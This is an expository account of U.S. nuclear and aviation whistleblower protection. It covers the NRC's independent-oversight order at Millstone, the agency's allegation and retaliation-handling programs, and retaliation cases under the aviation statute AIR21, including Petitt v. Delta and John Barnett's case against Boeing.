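The NRC issued its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) under its licensing powers, so it did not have to wait for a worker to file a complaint or for a judge to decide one. An order from August had already required outside engineers to check the company's design corrections.

The new order first gave Northeast 60 days to write and begin carrying out a comprehensive plan for resolving safety issues that employees raised and preventing retaliation against them. The plan had to address the root causes that the company and the review group had identified. It covered safety issues in general, including an engineer's concern about a design that met every rule. It is less certain that the nuclear statute protects an engineer who raises such a concern.

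Northeast also had 30 days to propose an outside overseer for the NRC's approval. Nobody on the overseer's team could have previously been directly involved in the activities it would oversee at Millstone. The team had to be able to survey employees, audit technical reviews and judge the company's harassment investigations, and it had unfettered access to the site. The NRC also had to approve the team's working plan, after a public meeting.

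The overseer reported to Northeast and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter, so management could not soften a finding before the regulator saw it. Northeast had to answer each recommendation. If an employee brought the overseer a safety concern, the overseer would first encourage the person to take it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If the employee refused both, the overseer would report the concern to the NRC. The overseer had to keep the person's identity confidential, except from the NRC.

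The order set no end date for oversight, which would continue until the company showed "by its performance," to the NRC's satisfaction, that it had corrected the conditions behind the order. This was sensible because the company had been commissioning studies of the same problems for five years. The NRC expected improvement to take some time and planned to review the need for oversight 12 to 24 months after the plan began.

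### Little Harbor Consultants

The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants as overseer in April 1997, subject to a final check of its financial independence. The firm's contract barred it from other work at any Northeast Utilities site for 12 months after the order ended. Travers (1999) explained in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's* that this restriction was meant to keep the firm from writing favorable reports in the hope of future business.

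The consultants drew up 12 attributes usually present at plants with a strong safety culture. They interviewed employees in a structured survey in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998, reviewed programs, and watched how managers dealt with incidents. They used this evidence to judge Northeast against four criteria it had set for restart. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that in the 1997 survey, 11 percent of workers knew of colleagues who would not take a concern to the company's employee concerns program, its channel outside the normal chain of command.

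Northeast meanwhile rebuilt that program, hired more staff for it, trained managers and set up a panel of employees to oversee the program. But in the summer of 1997, with Little Harbor already on site, a case of possible retaliation arose among employees working on motor-operated valves. Travers reported that both the company and Little Harbor reviewed it thoroughly and that the company took effective remedial action, though NRC enforcement was still pending in January 1999.

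By April 1998 Little Harbor had judged performance acceptable for restart on all four criteria, and NRC staff agreed after making their own evaluation. The commissioners authorized Unit 3's restart on June 15, 1998, and it restarted in July after more than two years shut down. Little Harbor stayed on after the restart.

The following January, the staff recommended closing the order. The company had sustained its performance for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor, employee surveys remained positive, and the NRC was receiving substantially fewer allegations. Allegations can fall because workers trust their managers or because they have given up, but the surveys, repeated site visits and Little Harbor's own assessment made trust the more likely explanation. The commissioners closed the order in March 1999.

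Northeast wanted to keep using Little Harbor for periodic assessments, which meant changing the 12-month bar. The staff did not object, citing the firm's record of criticism over 20 months and local residents who wanted it to stay. The waiver may have been reasonable here, but it weakens the bar in later cases, because an overseer that expects a waiver has the same reason to please the company as one with no bar.

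### Discrimination cases from 1993 to 1996

While the commissioners were considering closure, a new team was reviewing what had happened to individual workers. Jackson had appointed it in January 1999, after the NRC's inspector general questioned how the staff handled employee dismissals at Northeast. NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999) explains the team's reasoning on three cases.

In November 1993, two supervisors lost their positions in a reorganization, days after raising controversial safety issues with the vice president who ran the selection. Both had strong performance appraisals, yet the managers apparently never considered keeping them as supervisors and could not credibly explain why. The team concluded that the safety issues had influenced the decision.

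The second case concerned three of the 102 people whom Northeast laid off in January 1996. Managers had scored employees on a grid and checked the scores of people who had raised safety concerns to make sure nobody had targeted them. The three had scored badly, and their peers confirmed weaknesses in their work. The evidence did not support a finding of discrimination, although the team could not compare their grids with those of the employees Northeast kept, because the company had destroyed them.

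In the third case, an electrical engineering supervisor said his boss had threatened to fire him and a subordinate if safety modifications prolonged a refueling outage. He reported the threat to higher management and lost his job about nine months later, in August 1995, supposedly for poor performance. Management's main example was an incident that happened while he was on vacation. The team found that the stated reason was a pretext. An internal grievance committee had already ordered his reinstatement because company policy entitled him to a chance to improve.

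The team applied a contributing-factor test. The whistleblower's report had to have played a meaningful part in the employer's decision, but the team did not require proof that the decision depended on it. Northeast's record of retaliation could support an inference that other evidence had already established, but it could not prove that any particular person was a victim.

The team recommended no enforcement action because the 1996 order had already made the company correct the problem. The commissioners were somewhat stricter, and in April 1999 the NRC (1999) issued violation notices to the company and a former vice president for discriminating against three employees, and sent letters of reprimand to four other managers. It imposed no fine, citing the company's corrective work.

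### Why retaliation law was not enough

Section 211, the nuclear whistleblower statute, was in force throughout these events, and its 1992 amendments had made cases easier for workers to prove. The NRC had also cited Northeast for violations and, as Lochbaum notes, fined it over individual acts of retaliation. Yet the review group found the same problems continuing. One reason is that enforcement was slow. The NRC issued its violation notice more than five years after the supervisors lost their positions in 1993. The law also depends on workers who are willing to bring cases, and according to Time, those laid off in January 1996 could get severance pay only if they promised not to sue for harassment.

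The shutdown also cost Northeast far more than the NRC's fine did. In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million, then a record, for violations across the station. At the price Time had reported, that would have paid for about four days of replacement power. The shutdown cost at least $1 billion, Christianity Today reported, and Lochbaum writes that it nearly bankrupted the company. Unit 2 stayed down for more than three years and Unit 1 never reopened. Northeast therefore had a far stronger reason to satisfy the NRC's restart conditions than to avoid another retaliation case.

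Individual complaints still mattered, because the review group identified a pattern from them. Northeast also replaced nearly all of its management while the reactors were shut down, so the recovery cannot be credited to the overseer alone. Lochbaum, who directed nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists and often criticized the NRC, judged that the agency's interventions at Millstone and several other plants had lasting success. He attributed later problems there to causes such as poor maintenance and faulty equipment.

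The NRC's own reactor office believed Millstone should have been on the watch list about three years earlier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *By-the-Book NRC Chief Starts to Shake Up Old-Boy Agency*. The NRC already had the licensing powers it eventually used, but it did not use them to protect Millstone's workers until after Galatis had gone public.

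## How the NRC has handled employee safety concerns since the 1980s

The Millstone order was exceptional. In ordinary retaliation cases, the NRC relies on its own regulation, section 50.7 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.7). In 1977, a year before Congress passed the nuclear whistleblower law, the agency concluded that the Atomic Energy Act already let it investigate retaliation and penalize the companies responsible. It issued the regulation in 1982, according to *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997), a Government Accountability Office report on the industry's complaints about the system.

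10 CFR 50.7 forbids licensees, license applicants and their contractors from punishing employees for protected activity. The NRC can investigate and fine the company even if the worker never files a complaint with the Labor Department, for example because a technician missed the 180-day deadline or found a better job and wants no compensation. A later rule (NRC, 2007) also allowed fines on contractors.

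The NRC's penalty for retaliation depends partly on who retaliated. In 1997, the NRC placed retaliation by senior corporate managers in the most serious of four classes, with fines of up to $110,000 a day, and retaliation by first-line supervisors in the third. In December 1996, it fined the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey $80,000 for retaliation in 1993 and 1994 (Thompson, 1997, *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations*).

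The regulation's list of protected activities comes from section 211, the nuclear whistleblower statute. Under the regulation, these activities generally relate to administering or enforcing a "requirement" under the nuclear laws. The list is not exhaustive, so the NRC has some room to protect other activities. But an engineer who loses her job for reporting a danger that no requirement covers faces much the same difficulty under the regulation as under the statute.

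### From allegation to closure letter

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 defines an allegation as any unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities the agency regulates. An engineer can therefore ask the NRC to look at an inadequate design without naming a rule that the design breaks.

Workers can report a safety concern by calling a hotline or talking to an NRC inspector. Staff record each concern separately, and a review board in the regional office or at headquarters decides what to do. It can send inspectors, ask the company to look into the matter and reply, or refer suspected retaliation and deliberate violations to the agency's Office of Investigations. GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) describes procedures from May 1996 that require the NRC to write to the worker within 30 days of receiving the allegation, every six months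 after that, and within 30 days of finishing. The last letter closes the case and tells the worker what the agency found.

Asking the company to investigate saves inspectors' time, but it can reveal who raised the concern. The NRC does not publish allegation counts for most small licensees because a company with few employees could guess who complained. The agency issued a policy on protecting identities in 1996, and its staff inadvertently released names several times in the twelve months before that year's annual report, exposing people who had made allegations, according to Poslusny (1996), in *Annual Report of the Allegation Advisor*.

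The NRC handles retaliation complaints differently. The worker must first give facts that support each of the four elements of retaliation, much as OSHA requires. In 2024, 41 percent of the retaliation concerns from reactor sites met this requirement. The NRC may then offer mediation before it investigates. It offered mediation 18 times that year, and the parties agreed to it in eight cases. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

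If the worker and the company settle, the NRC does not investigate the alleged retaliation or penalize anyone for it. The worker gets a quicker result, and the agency argues that settling also limits the damage to the workplace. But nobody establishes whether the manager retaliated, and co-workers who saw a colleague leave may never learn that the company paid.

### The review of 1993 and 1994

Much of this system dates from a reassessment that began in July 1993, the same month the NRC's inspector general reported that workers thought the agency did little to protect them. Until then the NRC had investigated few retaliation complaints itself and had usually waited for the Secretary of Labor's final decision. Cases awaiting that decision sat in an office that the Labor Department's inspector general called a "burial ground", where the 26 oldest had waited an average of 7.5 years. Because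 the NRC has only five years to seek a fine, it lost the chance in some cases.

A team under James Lieberman, the NRC's enforcement director, held public meetings around the country. At one in New London, Connecticut, Stephen Scace, the Northeast Utilities vice president in charge of Millstone, described a concerns program with drop boxes, a toll-free line and 32 volunteer representatives among the staff (NRC, 1993). The nuclear organization had 3,000 people, but workers had contacted the volunteers just over 30 times since mid-1992, more than a year earlier. About a fifth of those contacts, or roughly six, involved nuclear safety.

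Scace asked the NRC not to make such programs compulsory, arguing that each company knew best what suited its own workers. He had a point, since a company can set up a hotline that its workers don't trust. He also cited an NRC report from that June, which found employees "overwhelmingly confident" that they could resolve safety concerns through their managers. But George Galatis, the Millstone engineer, had been arguing with those managers for a year. Three years later the NRC ordered the company to rebuild its program under outside supervision.

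An NRC review team concluded in January 1994 that neither the NRC nor the Labor Department gave workers enough protection, and it made 47 recommendations. The NRC adopted most of them. It appointed a senior official to oversee allegations, began evaluating every retaliation complaint, and in April 1996 told its investigators to pursue all high-priority cases without waiting for the Labor Department. It decided not to ask Congress to raise the maximum fine from $100,000 to $500,000 a day. It also declined to survey plant workers about whether they felt free to raise concerns, citing the cost.

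### The 1997 study of nuclear employees

Representative John Dingell and Senator Joseph Lieberman asked GAO to check how far these reforms had gone. In 1996, its staff compiled the cases closed at each stage of the Labor Department's process between October 1993 and June 1996. They visited two plants and interviewed ten workers who had alleged retaliation, eight lawyers, officials of three companies that had faced many complaints, and the industry's trade association.

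| Stage at the Labor Department | Cases | Average time | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investigation | 164 | 128 days | 22 |
| Judge's recommended decision | 118 | 271 days | 49 |
| Secretary's final decision | 217 | 3.3 years in fiscal 1994, 1.3 years in fiscal 1996 | 74 |

The law allowed 30 days for an investigation, but only 16 percent of investigations met that limit. GAO could not work out how long any one worker waited in total, because the Labor Department's offices kept separate databases that did not match. The NRC's files lacked 22 of the 217 final decisions. The NRC also had no systematic record of settlements, so it could not easily spot a company that repeatedly paid workers to drop complaints.

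GAO criticized the NRC most for not knowing whether plant employees felt free to raise safety concerns. The agency learned of a bad workplace mainly after something had gone wrong there, and the Millstone review group had found that NRC inspectors understated the chilling effect. GAO recommended that the NRC use a survey or another systematic method to assess this. GAO's ten interviews with people who had already complained cannot show how common fear was across the industry, but its finding about the NRC did not depend on them.

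Industry managers thought that the two agencies duplicated each other's work. According to the companion report, some told GAO that employees threatened to file complaints to avoid layoffs or bad evaluations, though neither the managers nor their trade association had figures on how often this happened. NRC investigators found no discrimination in 96 of the 106 cases they closed in fiscal 1996. Some of those complaints were surely baseless, but investigators would also find no discrimination if a manager retaliated and left no evidence.

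### Policies without the force of rules

In May 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement on the freedom of nuclear workers to raise concerns about safety hazards and violations. It asked companies to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, meaning a workplace where people raise such concerns without fear of retaliation. It also encouraged them to keep paying a worker who alleged retaliation until the Labor Department made its first finding. If the department found discrimination, the NRC would count the payments in the company's favor.

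The NRC cannot fine a company for departing from a policy statement. Its staff later proposed a regulation on overseeing safety-conscious work environments, after the work of a task group formed in 2000. The commissioners rejected the proposal and asked for guidance on best practices instead, according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*. The staff issued that guidance in 2005.

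A 2011 policy statement went further by addressing safety culture, which the NRC defines in terms of a shared commitment to put safety ahead of competing goals. The freedom to raise concerns is only one part of safety culture. At Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor vessel head by 2002, workers reported problems but managers left them unresolved. Lochbaum explained that the NRC leaves direct assessment of safety culture to plant owners and steps in when it sees signs of trouble.

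The NRC usually starts by sending the company a chilling-effect letter, in which it says that workers may be afraid to speak up and asks what the company will do about it. In the 1990s the NRC sent these letters after the Labor Department found retaliation, and GAO noted that the NRC did little to check the replies. The NRC now typically sends one when it concludes for itself that workers are afraid to raise concerns. It sent one to Holtec, which owns the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, after inspectors found a chilled work environment (NRC, 2026).

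### Watts Bar and St. Lucie

Such problems persisted for years at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The NRC received 64 allegations about its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, then under construction, in fiscal 1992 and 68 in 1994. The agency imposed what Thompson called significant civil penalties on the company for retaliation. It also reviewed the company's employee concerns program as part of the work leading to Watts Bar's operating license. The company hired a large staff for the program, and its inspector general surveyed workers across the site.

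By fiscal 1996, allegations had halved to 32, and those of harassment and intimidation had fallen from a high of 27 to 7. These numbers overstate the improvement because construction was ending and thousands of potential complainants had left or would soon leave. In March 2016, the NRC wrote to the company about a chilled work environment at the plant, after several licensed control-room operators alleged that managers were putting schedules ahead of safety. The NRC acted even though doing so does not necessarily break a rule. The company replied in April that it had changed several senior managers, its communications and some of its procedures.

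Thompson listed the St. Lucie plant in Florida among the plants with the most allegations in 1996. Inspectors that year judged its concerns program effective but found that workers doubted it would protect their identities. Allegations from people who worked at the site rose from 4 to 20 in 2024, when the median for operating sites was 3.

That June, NRC inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They felt free to raise concerns, although most were hesitant to use the concerns program. A specialist then led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors, and found that the behavior of senior managers had made most operators unwilling to take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command.

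The NRC made follow-up inspections in December and the following March, and found no new problems in the second. It sent no chilling-effect letters in 2024, although it confirmed the problem at St. Lucie that year. It closed all six retaliation concerns from the plant without confirming any, and a third of the people who raised them chose not to pursue them.

### Recent numbers

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, slightly fewer than the 268 it received in 2023 but well above the totals for 2020 to 2022. Over five years it substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about other users of nuclear material. The 2024 rates were lower, at 18 and 39 percent, partly because some cases were still open.

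Retaliation was the largest category of concern. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. In the cases that had passed the first check and closed, 83 percent of the workers had withdrawn their concerns after the NRC offered them mediation or an investigation. The Office of Investigations opened 19 whistleblower cases in fiscal 2024, the most since 2019, according to Exchange Monitor's *Round Up*.

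The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 12 allegations from workers at Palisades in the first nine months of 2026, more than at any other reactor site, and only two from workers at St. Lucie. Thompson warned in 1997 that such counts mean little by themselves. Workers who bring many concerns to the company and few to the NRC probably trust the company, but those who bring few to either may be content or frightened.

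### Fear inside the NRC

Lochbaum also applied the NRC's standards to the agency itself. In a survey of federal employees, the share of NRC staff who said they could not disclose a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal rose from 8 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2015. The agency had intervened at Davis-Besse when 7 percent of workers said they could not raise concerns without fear.

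NRC staff who disagree with a draft document can refuse to sign it, which is called a non-concurrence, and they can formally challenge a final position. Of those who filed a non-concurrence in 2013, 75 percent felt it had hurt their performance appraisals and 63 percent reported that the agency had excluded them from work. In 2012, only 15 percent of all staff said they would be willing to file a formal challenge.

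The comparison with plants is rough because the surveys asked different questions, and when the NRC intervened at a plant it usually had allegations or inspection findings as well as survey percentages. Lochbaum did not compare the NRC with other federal agencies, some of which may do worse. The answers from people who had dissented are harder to dismiss, even though they came from a small part of the staff.

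### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review and rewrite its rules by November 23, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The work has run late, and in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, listed February 2027 as the date for the final rules on environmental reviews and radiation protection.

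The ban on retaliation was still in place after the first year of the overhaul. The companion rules to 10 CFR 50.7 for new reactors and for nuclear materials were in force in July 2026. The NRC was still publishing allegation counts in the fall, and the letter to Holtec shows that it still acts when employees are afraid to raise concerns.

The NRC has reorganized itself and revised its reactor oversight process, through which it inspects and rates plants. It has also overhauled its Differing Views Program for staff who disagree with agency decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). In a September letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) website, senators questioned whether the agency had weighed the combined effect of 27 rulemakings on safety and independent oversight, and asked for the non-concurrences its staff had filed.

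The same letter criticized the NRC's July proposal to replace a radiation rule with defined dose thresholds, which could weaken whistleblower protection without amending 10 CFR 50.7. The current rule requires plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits, so a technician who complains that a badly planned job exposed her crew to avoidable radiation is reporting a possible violation. If the NRC adopts the thresholds, a complaint about avoidable exposure below them could become a report of a hazard that breaks no rule, and her protection would depend on the vague last item in section 211.

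## The aviation whistleblower law AIR21, 2000 to 2026

Congress gave aviation workers a whistleblower law in 2000, more than 21 years after it protected nuclear workers. The law is one section of the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), which took effect that April. Until then, section 11(c) of the general workplace safety law protected a mechanic who complained about fumes in the hangar, but not one who complained about a cracked part that endangered only the passengers.

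One reason for the delay may be that losing a job used to do less lasting harm to a pilot. According to a Labor Department judge in *Hirst v. Southeast Airlines*, a 2004 decision summarized in a U.S. Department of Labor digest (2021), a pilot whose managers wanted him to overlook a fault could once resign or let the airline fire him, then explain the circumstances to his next employer. The Pilot Records Improvement Act of 1996 made this much harder because it required airlines to pass on a former pilot's records. Congress wanted to stop dangerous pilots from moving between airlines, but an entry for "unsatisfactory performance" could now also follow an honest pilot for the rest of his career. The judge saw AIR21 as a counterbalance to the 1996 act. This does not explain why mechanics, whose records the act did not cover, also had to wait until 2000.

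Hirst had questioned an increase in his airplane's maximum weight from 105,000 to 108,000 pounds. A captain assured him that the new figure complied with federal rules. Hirst asked for that assurance in writing, and the captain told him to fly. When he refused, the captain told him to turn in his manuals and identification the next day. The judge ruled that the airline had fired him illegally.

### What the statute protects

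The current text, which appears in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, protects workers who give their employer or the federal government information about a "violation or alleged violation" of aviation safety law, including any order, regulation or standard of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It also protects workers who file or join a proceeding about a violation, or testify in one. The protection extends to workers who have not yet reported anything if their employer knows that a report is coming.

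The statute gives workers 90 days to file a complaint and does not let them move a delayed case to federal court (a "kick-out"), but an employer's objection does not suspend a reinstatement order. If the complaint is frivolous or in bad faith, the Labor Department can award the employer up to $1,000 in attorney's fees.

The FAA counts approved manuals, training programs and waivers among its standards, so a mechanic who reports that a crew skipped a step in an FAA-accepted manual is reporting a violation. FAA rules also require the pilot in command to suspend operations after learning of a hazard to safe flight, so a captain who flies into a known hazard commits a violation. OSHA explains that the pilot may refuse to fly when the crew is too tired.

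The rules give other workers less help. Suppose a structural engineer concludes that a bracket will crack after ten years of service, although the design passed every FAA test. If she concedes that it meets every standard, she is reporting only a hazard, and AIR21 has no clause that covers hazards. It also lacks the catch-all phrase that might protect her under the nuclear statute.

Judges also disagree about what counts as protected activity. In *Bondurant v. Southwest Airlines*, a judge dismissed the case of a worker who had complained about how the airline carried cargo, finding that he had not engaged in protected activity. The Administrative Review Board set that decision aside and sent the case back, according to National Law Review.

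### Two agencies, two inquiries

When an aviation worker files a retaliation complaint, the Labor Department must notify the FAA of the allegations, and OSHA later sends the FAA its findings. According to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program* page, the FAA investigates only the alleged safety violation, while OSHA investigates the retaliation complaint.

Workers can report a violation even if they have not suffered retaliation. The FAA tells them to contact its local flight standards office immediately, or the office that oversees the manufacturer if the problem is in a factory, and they can also call its hotline. A worker who has missed the 90-day deadline can still report the safety problem, but the delay may make enforcement harder. FAA employees use the hotline or an internal program instead of AIR21. The NRC publishes allegation totals every year, but the FAA's page on its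 AIR21 program has no figures on how many reports the agency receives or how many its inspectors confirm.

The FAA also warns workers that a complaint gives them no special status with their employer, because the law helps them only after retaliation has happened.

### The 2020 amendment

The original law covered airlines and their contractors and subcontractors. Workers at Boeing and other manufacturers therefore had to argue that their employer was an airline's contractor and did safety-sensitive work for it. This argument sometimes succeeded. OSHA's guidance mentions a company that made parts under FAA approval and counted as a contractor to the airlines that bought them.

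Other cases stalled over whether the law covered the employer. An employee of the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier alleged that it had fired him for reporting safety problems on an aircraft the company had flight-tested in Wichita, Kansas. OSHA dismissed his complaint because Bombardier was not an air carrier. A Labor Department judge let the case continue, and the company sued to stop it. In 2015 a federal court refused to intervene before the department had finished with the case. The parties settled the next year without a final ruling on coverage, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

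Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 and drew attention to how the company had designed the aircraft and what it had told the FAA. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which rewrote AIR21's list of covered employers in section 118. AIR21 now applies to airlines, companies that hold FAA certificates to design or build aircraft, and the contractors, subcontractors and suppliers of both. Congress also replaced the phrase "air carrier safety" with "aviation safety," so a factory worker no longer has to connect a report to an airline.

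But Congress kept the words "violation or alleged violation," so although the engineer with the bracket now clearly works for a covered employer, her report is no better protected than before.

Other parts of the 2020 act may help her indirectly. Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA already required this of airlines and extended the requirement to manufacturers in 2024. If a manufacturer's procedures require it to assess the danger she has identified and managers refuse, she can report the refusal as a violation. The act also forbids managers to interfere with employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf.

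The amendment left two coverage problems. The old wording still governs older cases, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* records a July 2026 ruling by the Board that a hospital and its anesthesiology contractor were not air carriers under that wording. The law now covers suppliers, but many are abroad. In *Shi v. Moog* (2019), a man employed in China by a Chinese company complained about counterfeit parts that he said went into American aircraft. The Board held that AIR21 did not protect him because his main workplace was outside the United States.

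### Karlene Petitt and Delta

Karlene Petitt was a first officer, or second-in-command pilot, at Delta Air Lines. On November 3, 2015, she emailed her superiors that managers' "fear-based tactics" were inconsistent with the airline's safety management system and asked for a meeting. Six days later Captain Jim Graham, a vice president of flight operations, suggested a "Section 15" in an email. That section of the pilots' union contract lets Delta remove pilots from duty and send them for a medical evaluation.

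The U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020) describes what followed. On January 28, 2016, Petitt gave Graham and Steve Dickson, the senior vice president, a 43-page report on pilot fatigue, training, training records and the safety management system. On March 8 an equal-opportunity manager interviewed her for about three hours and then contacted Delta's lawyers. On March 17 Graham decided to use Section 15, and five days later the regional chief pilot handed Petitt a letter that took her off duty because of concerns about her mental health. While she was grounded, Delta invited her to present her safety ideas to its managers, which she did on April 27.

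Delta's psychiatrist diagnosed Petitt with bipolar disorder, which disqualifies a pilot from flying, and she received his findings on Christmas Eve. In February 2017 a Mayo Clinic panel, acting as the examiner for her side, found no psychiatric disorder. One of its doctors wrote that the evidence supported "an organizational/corporate effort to remove this pilot from the rolls." The contract called for a neutral third doctor to settle the disagreement, and he found her fit to fly. The doctor who ran the process for Delta had meanwhile reported the bipolar diagnosis to the FAA, although he testified that the process was supposed to keep the FAA out. By the judge's count, Petitt was away from flying for 22 months.

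Petitt had complained to OSHA in June 2016, less than 90 days after the letter. The statute gives OSHA 60 days, but the agency took 25 months to dismiss the complaint for insufficient evidence. She asked for a hearing, and Judge Scott Morris heard the case over nine days in the spring of 2019.

Delta conceded that the law protected her January report, but argued that the equal-opportunity interview alone had led to the referral. It pointed to the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a first officer with a history of mental illness deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, and said that Graham could not ignore a doctor's advice. Morris accepted part of this argument. He considered Section 15 a valuable safety tool and found that the interview report and the doctor's recommendation were strong factors in the decision.

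Petitt only had to show that her safety reports were also a factor, and Graham's email of November 2015 proved that he had considered Section 15 four months before the interview. In his deposition Graham had also given her earlier conduct as a reason, which contradicted what Delta said at the hearing. No witness questioned her flying. Petitt had asked for $30 million. Morris ruled for her in December 2020 and ordered Delta to pay her $500,000 in compensatory damages, restore or pay for the vacation she had used, pay her at the top first officer's rate from then on, and email his decision to its pilots.

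In March 2022 the Administrative Review Board upheld the finding of retaliation and the vacation pay, but sent the higher salary and the $500,000 award back to Morris. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's summary, the Board found that the higher salary would leave Petitt better off than before the retaliation. It also found too little evidence for the $500,000, which rested mainly on her testimony about sleepless nights. Morris had noted that earlier AIR21 awards for emotional distress ranged from $3,000 to $100,000.

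The Board also rejected Morris's view that any referral for a mental health evaluation is an adverse action. It said judges must look at each case, including how long the evaluation lasted, whether it was routine, and whether the airline treated other pilots the same way. It agreed that Delta had acted in bad faith toward Petitt.

The Board treated Petitt's first email as protected activity even though it was about intimidation and safety culture and did not identify a particular unsafe flight. The email was protected because the FAA regulates safety management systems and because Petitt was asking for a meeting to report an alleged violation. Some complaints about unaddressed hazards can therefore count as violation reports when a rule requires the company to deal with hazards.

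Delta petitioned the Eleventh Circuit. In June 2022, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Order Granting Complainant’s Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post* gave the airline 30 days to send Morris's decision to its pilots. Morris rejected Delta's claim that sending it would damage the airline's reputation, writing that "actions dictate consequences." Delta later dropped its appeal, calling this a "business decision," according to AVweb's *Delta Abandons Appeal Of Pilot Suspension Award*. The two sides settled in October 2022, more than six years after Petitt's complaint, for a sum that Flying's *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns* put at $500,000.

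By then Dickson had led the FAA, the agency that investigates the safety allegations in AIR21 complaints. At his Senate confirmation he said that Petitt's statements and behavior had "raised legitimate questions about her fitness to fly." *Flying* reported that he had referred her to the psychiatrist, but Morris attributed the referral mainly to Graham.

### John Barnett and Boeing

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years, the last six as a quality manager at the 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. He gave his account of what happened there in his *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed with the Labor Department, but no judge ever decided whether it was true.

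Barnett alleged that managers let mechanics inspect their own work without FAA approval and pressed him to close out lost defective parts without an investigation. In 2014 he found that floor fasteners were shedding titanium slivers up to three inches long onto wiring and electrical boxes. He wanted the ceiling panels below removed so workers could clean the equipment, but a manager told him this would cost too much. In 2016, he said, 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles failed to fire in a test. In both cases his superiors took him off the work. His complaint mostly presented such dangers as breaches of FAA rules on inspection and record-keeping, an approach that AIR21's wording encourages.

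He also said that managers criticized him in his 2014 review for using email "to express process violations" and asked him to work through the "grey areas." By his account, they put him on a 60-day corrective plan but did not tell him for almost a month. He said they later blocked his transfers to other Boeing jobs, and that in January 2017 he learned his name was on a list titled "Quality Managers to get rid of."

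Barnett complained to OSHA on January 16, 2017, went on medical leave a week later, and retired on March 1. Most of the events in his complaint had happened long before the 90-day filing period, so his lawyers argued that the events formed a hostile work environment, a single pattern of harassment that had continued into that period. The Supreme Court had accepted this kind of claim in a 2002 discrimination case. His lawyers also argued that Boeing had made his job so intolerable that his retirement amounted to a firing.

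His case did not reach a Labor Department judge until February 2021, four years after he filed. The docket in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case’s Legal Docket* (2024) shows that a judge refused to dismiss part of the case in May 2022 and dismissed Boeing's breach-of-contract counterclaim that November. A hearing notice followed in July 2023, and the judge then twice granted Barnett's requests for more evidence from Boeing, once only in part. The case was given a new schedule in February 2024.

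On March 9, 2024, after several days of questioning, Barnett shot himself in Charleston during a break in his deposition. He was 62. A year later his family sued Boeing for wrongful death, alleging that its treatment of him had driven him to suicide. The company settled before answering the suit in court, according to Newsday's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death*. The payment for the death claim was at least $50,000, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs, according to a filing that September (Claims Journal, 2025). A separate, confidential agreement ended his retaliation case. Boeing denied that it had contributed to his death and said it had reviewed and addressed his concerns years earlier.

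Barnett died two months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and other workers' complaints drew attention that spring. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April that the company had taken shortcuts in joining sections of the 787's fuselage, which Boeing disputed. Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, which built fuselages for Boeing, had complained to the Labor Department that Spirit fired him for reporting defects. He died of an infection that spring. The 2020 amendment covered Spirit as a supplier to an aircraft manufacturer.

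The engineers' union SPEEA (2024) described two Boeing engineers who checked work on the FAA's behalf. One left, and the other filed an internal complaint alleging interference and retaliation, which Boeing had to report to the FAA. Boeing told the engineer that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of interference or retaliation and closed the case. It then refused to give the union a copy of its report.

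### Reinstatement orders that courts may not enforce

AIR21 lets OSHA order a fired worker back to the job while the employer appeals, but it is doubtful that anyone can enforce the order. The statute authorizes the Labor Department and the worker to sue over "an order issued under paragraph (3)," which deals with final orders. A reinstatement order issued before the appeal is a preliminary order, which comes under paragraph (2). The FAA's power to fine an employer for disobeying an order also covers only orders under paragraph (3).

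Workers can answer that Congress expressly said an objection does not suspend reinstatement, a rule that would mean little if employers could ignore the order. Paragraph (2) also requires a preliminary order to provide "the relief prescribed by paragraph (3)(B)," so a judge could treat the two kinds of order as linked.

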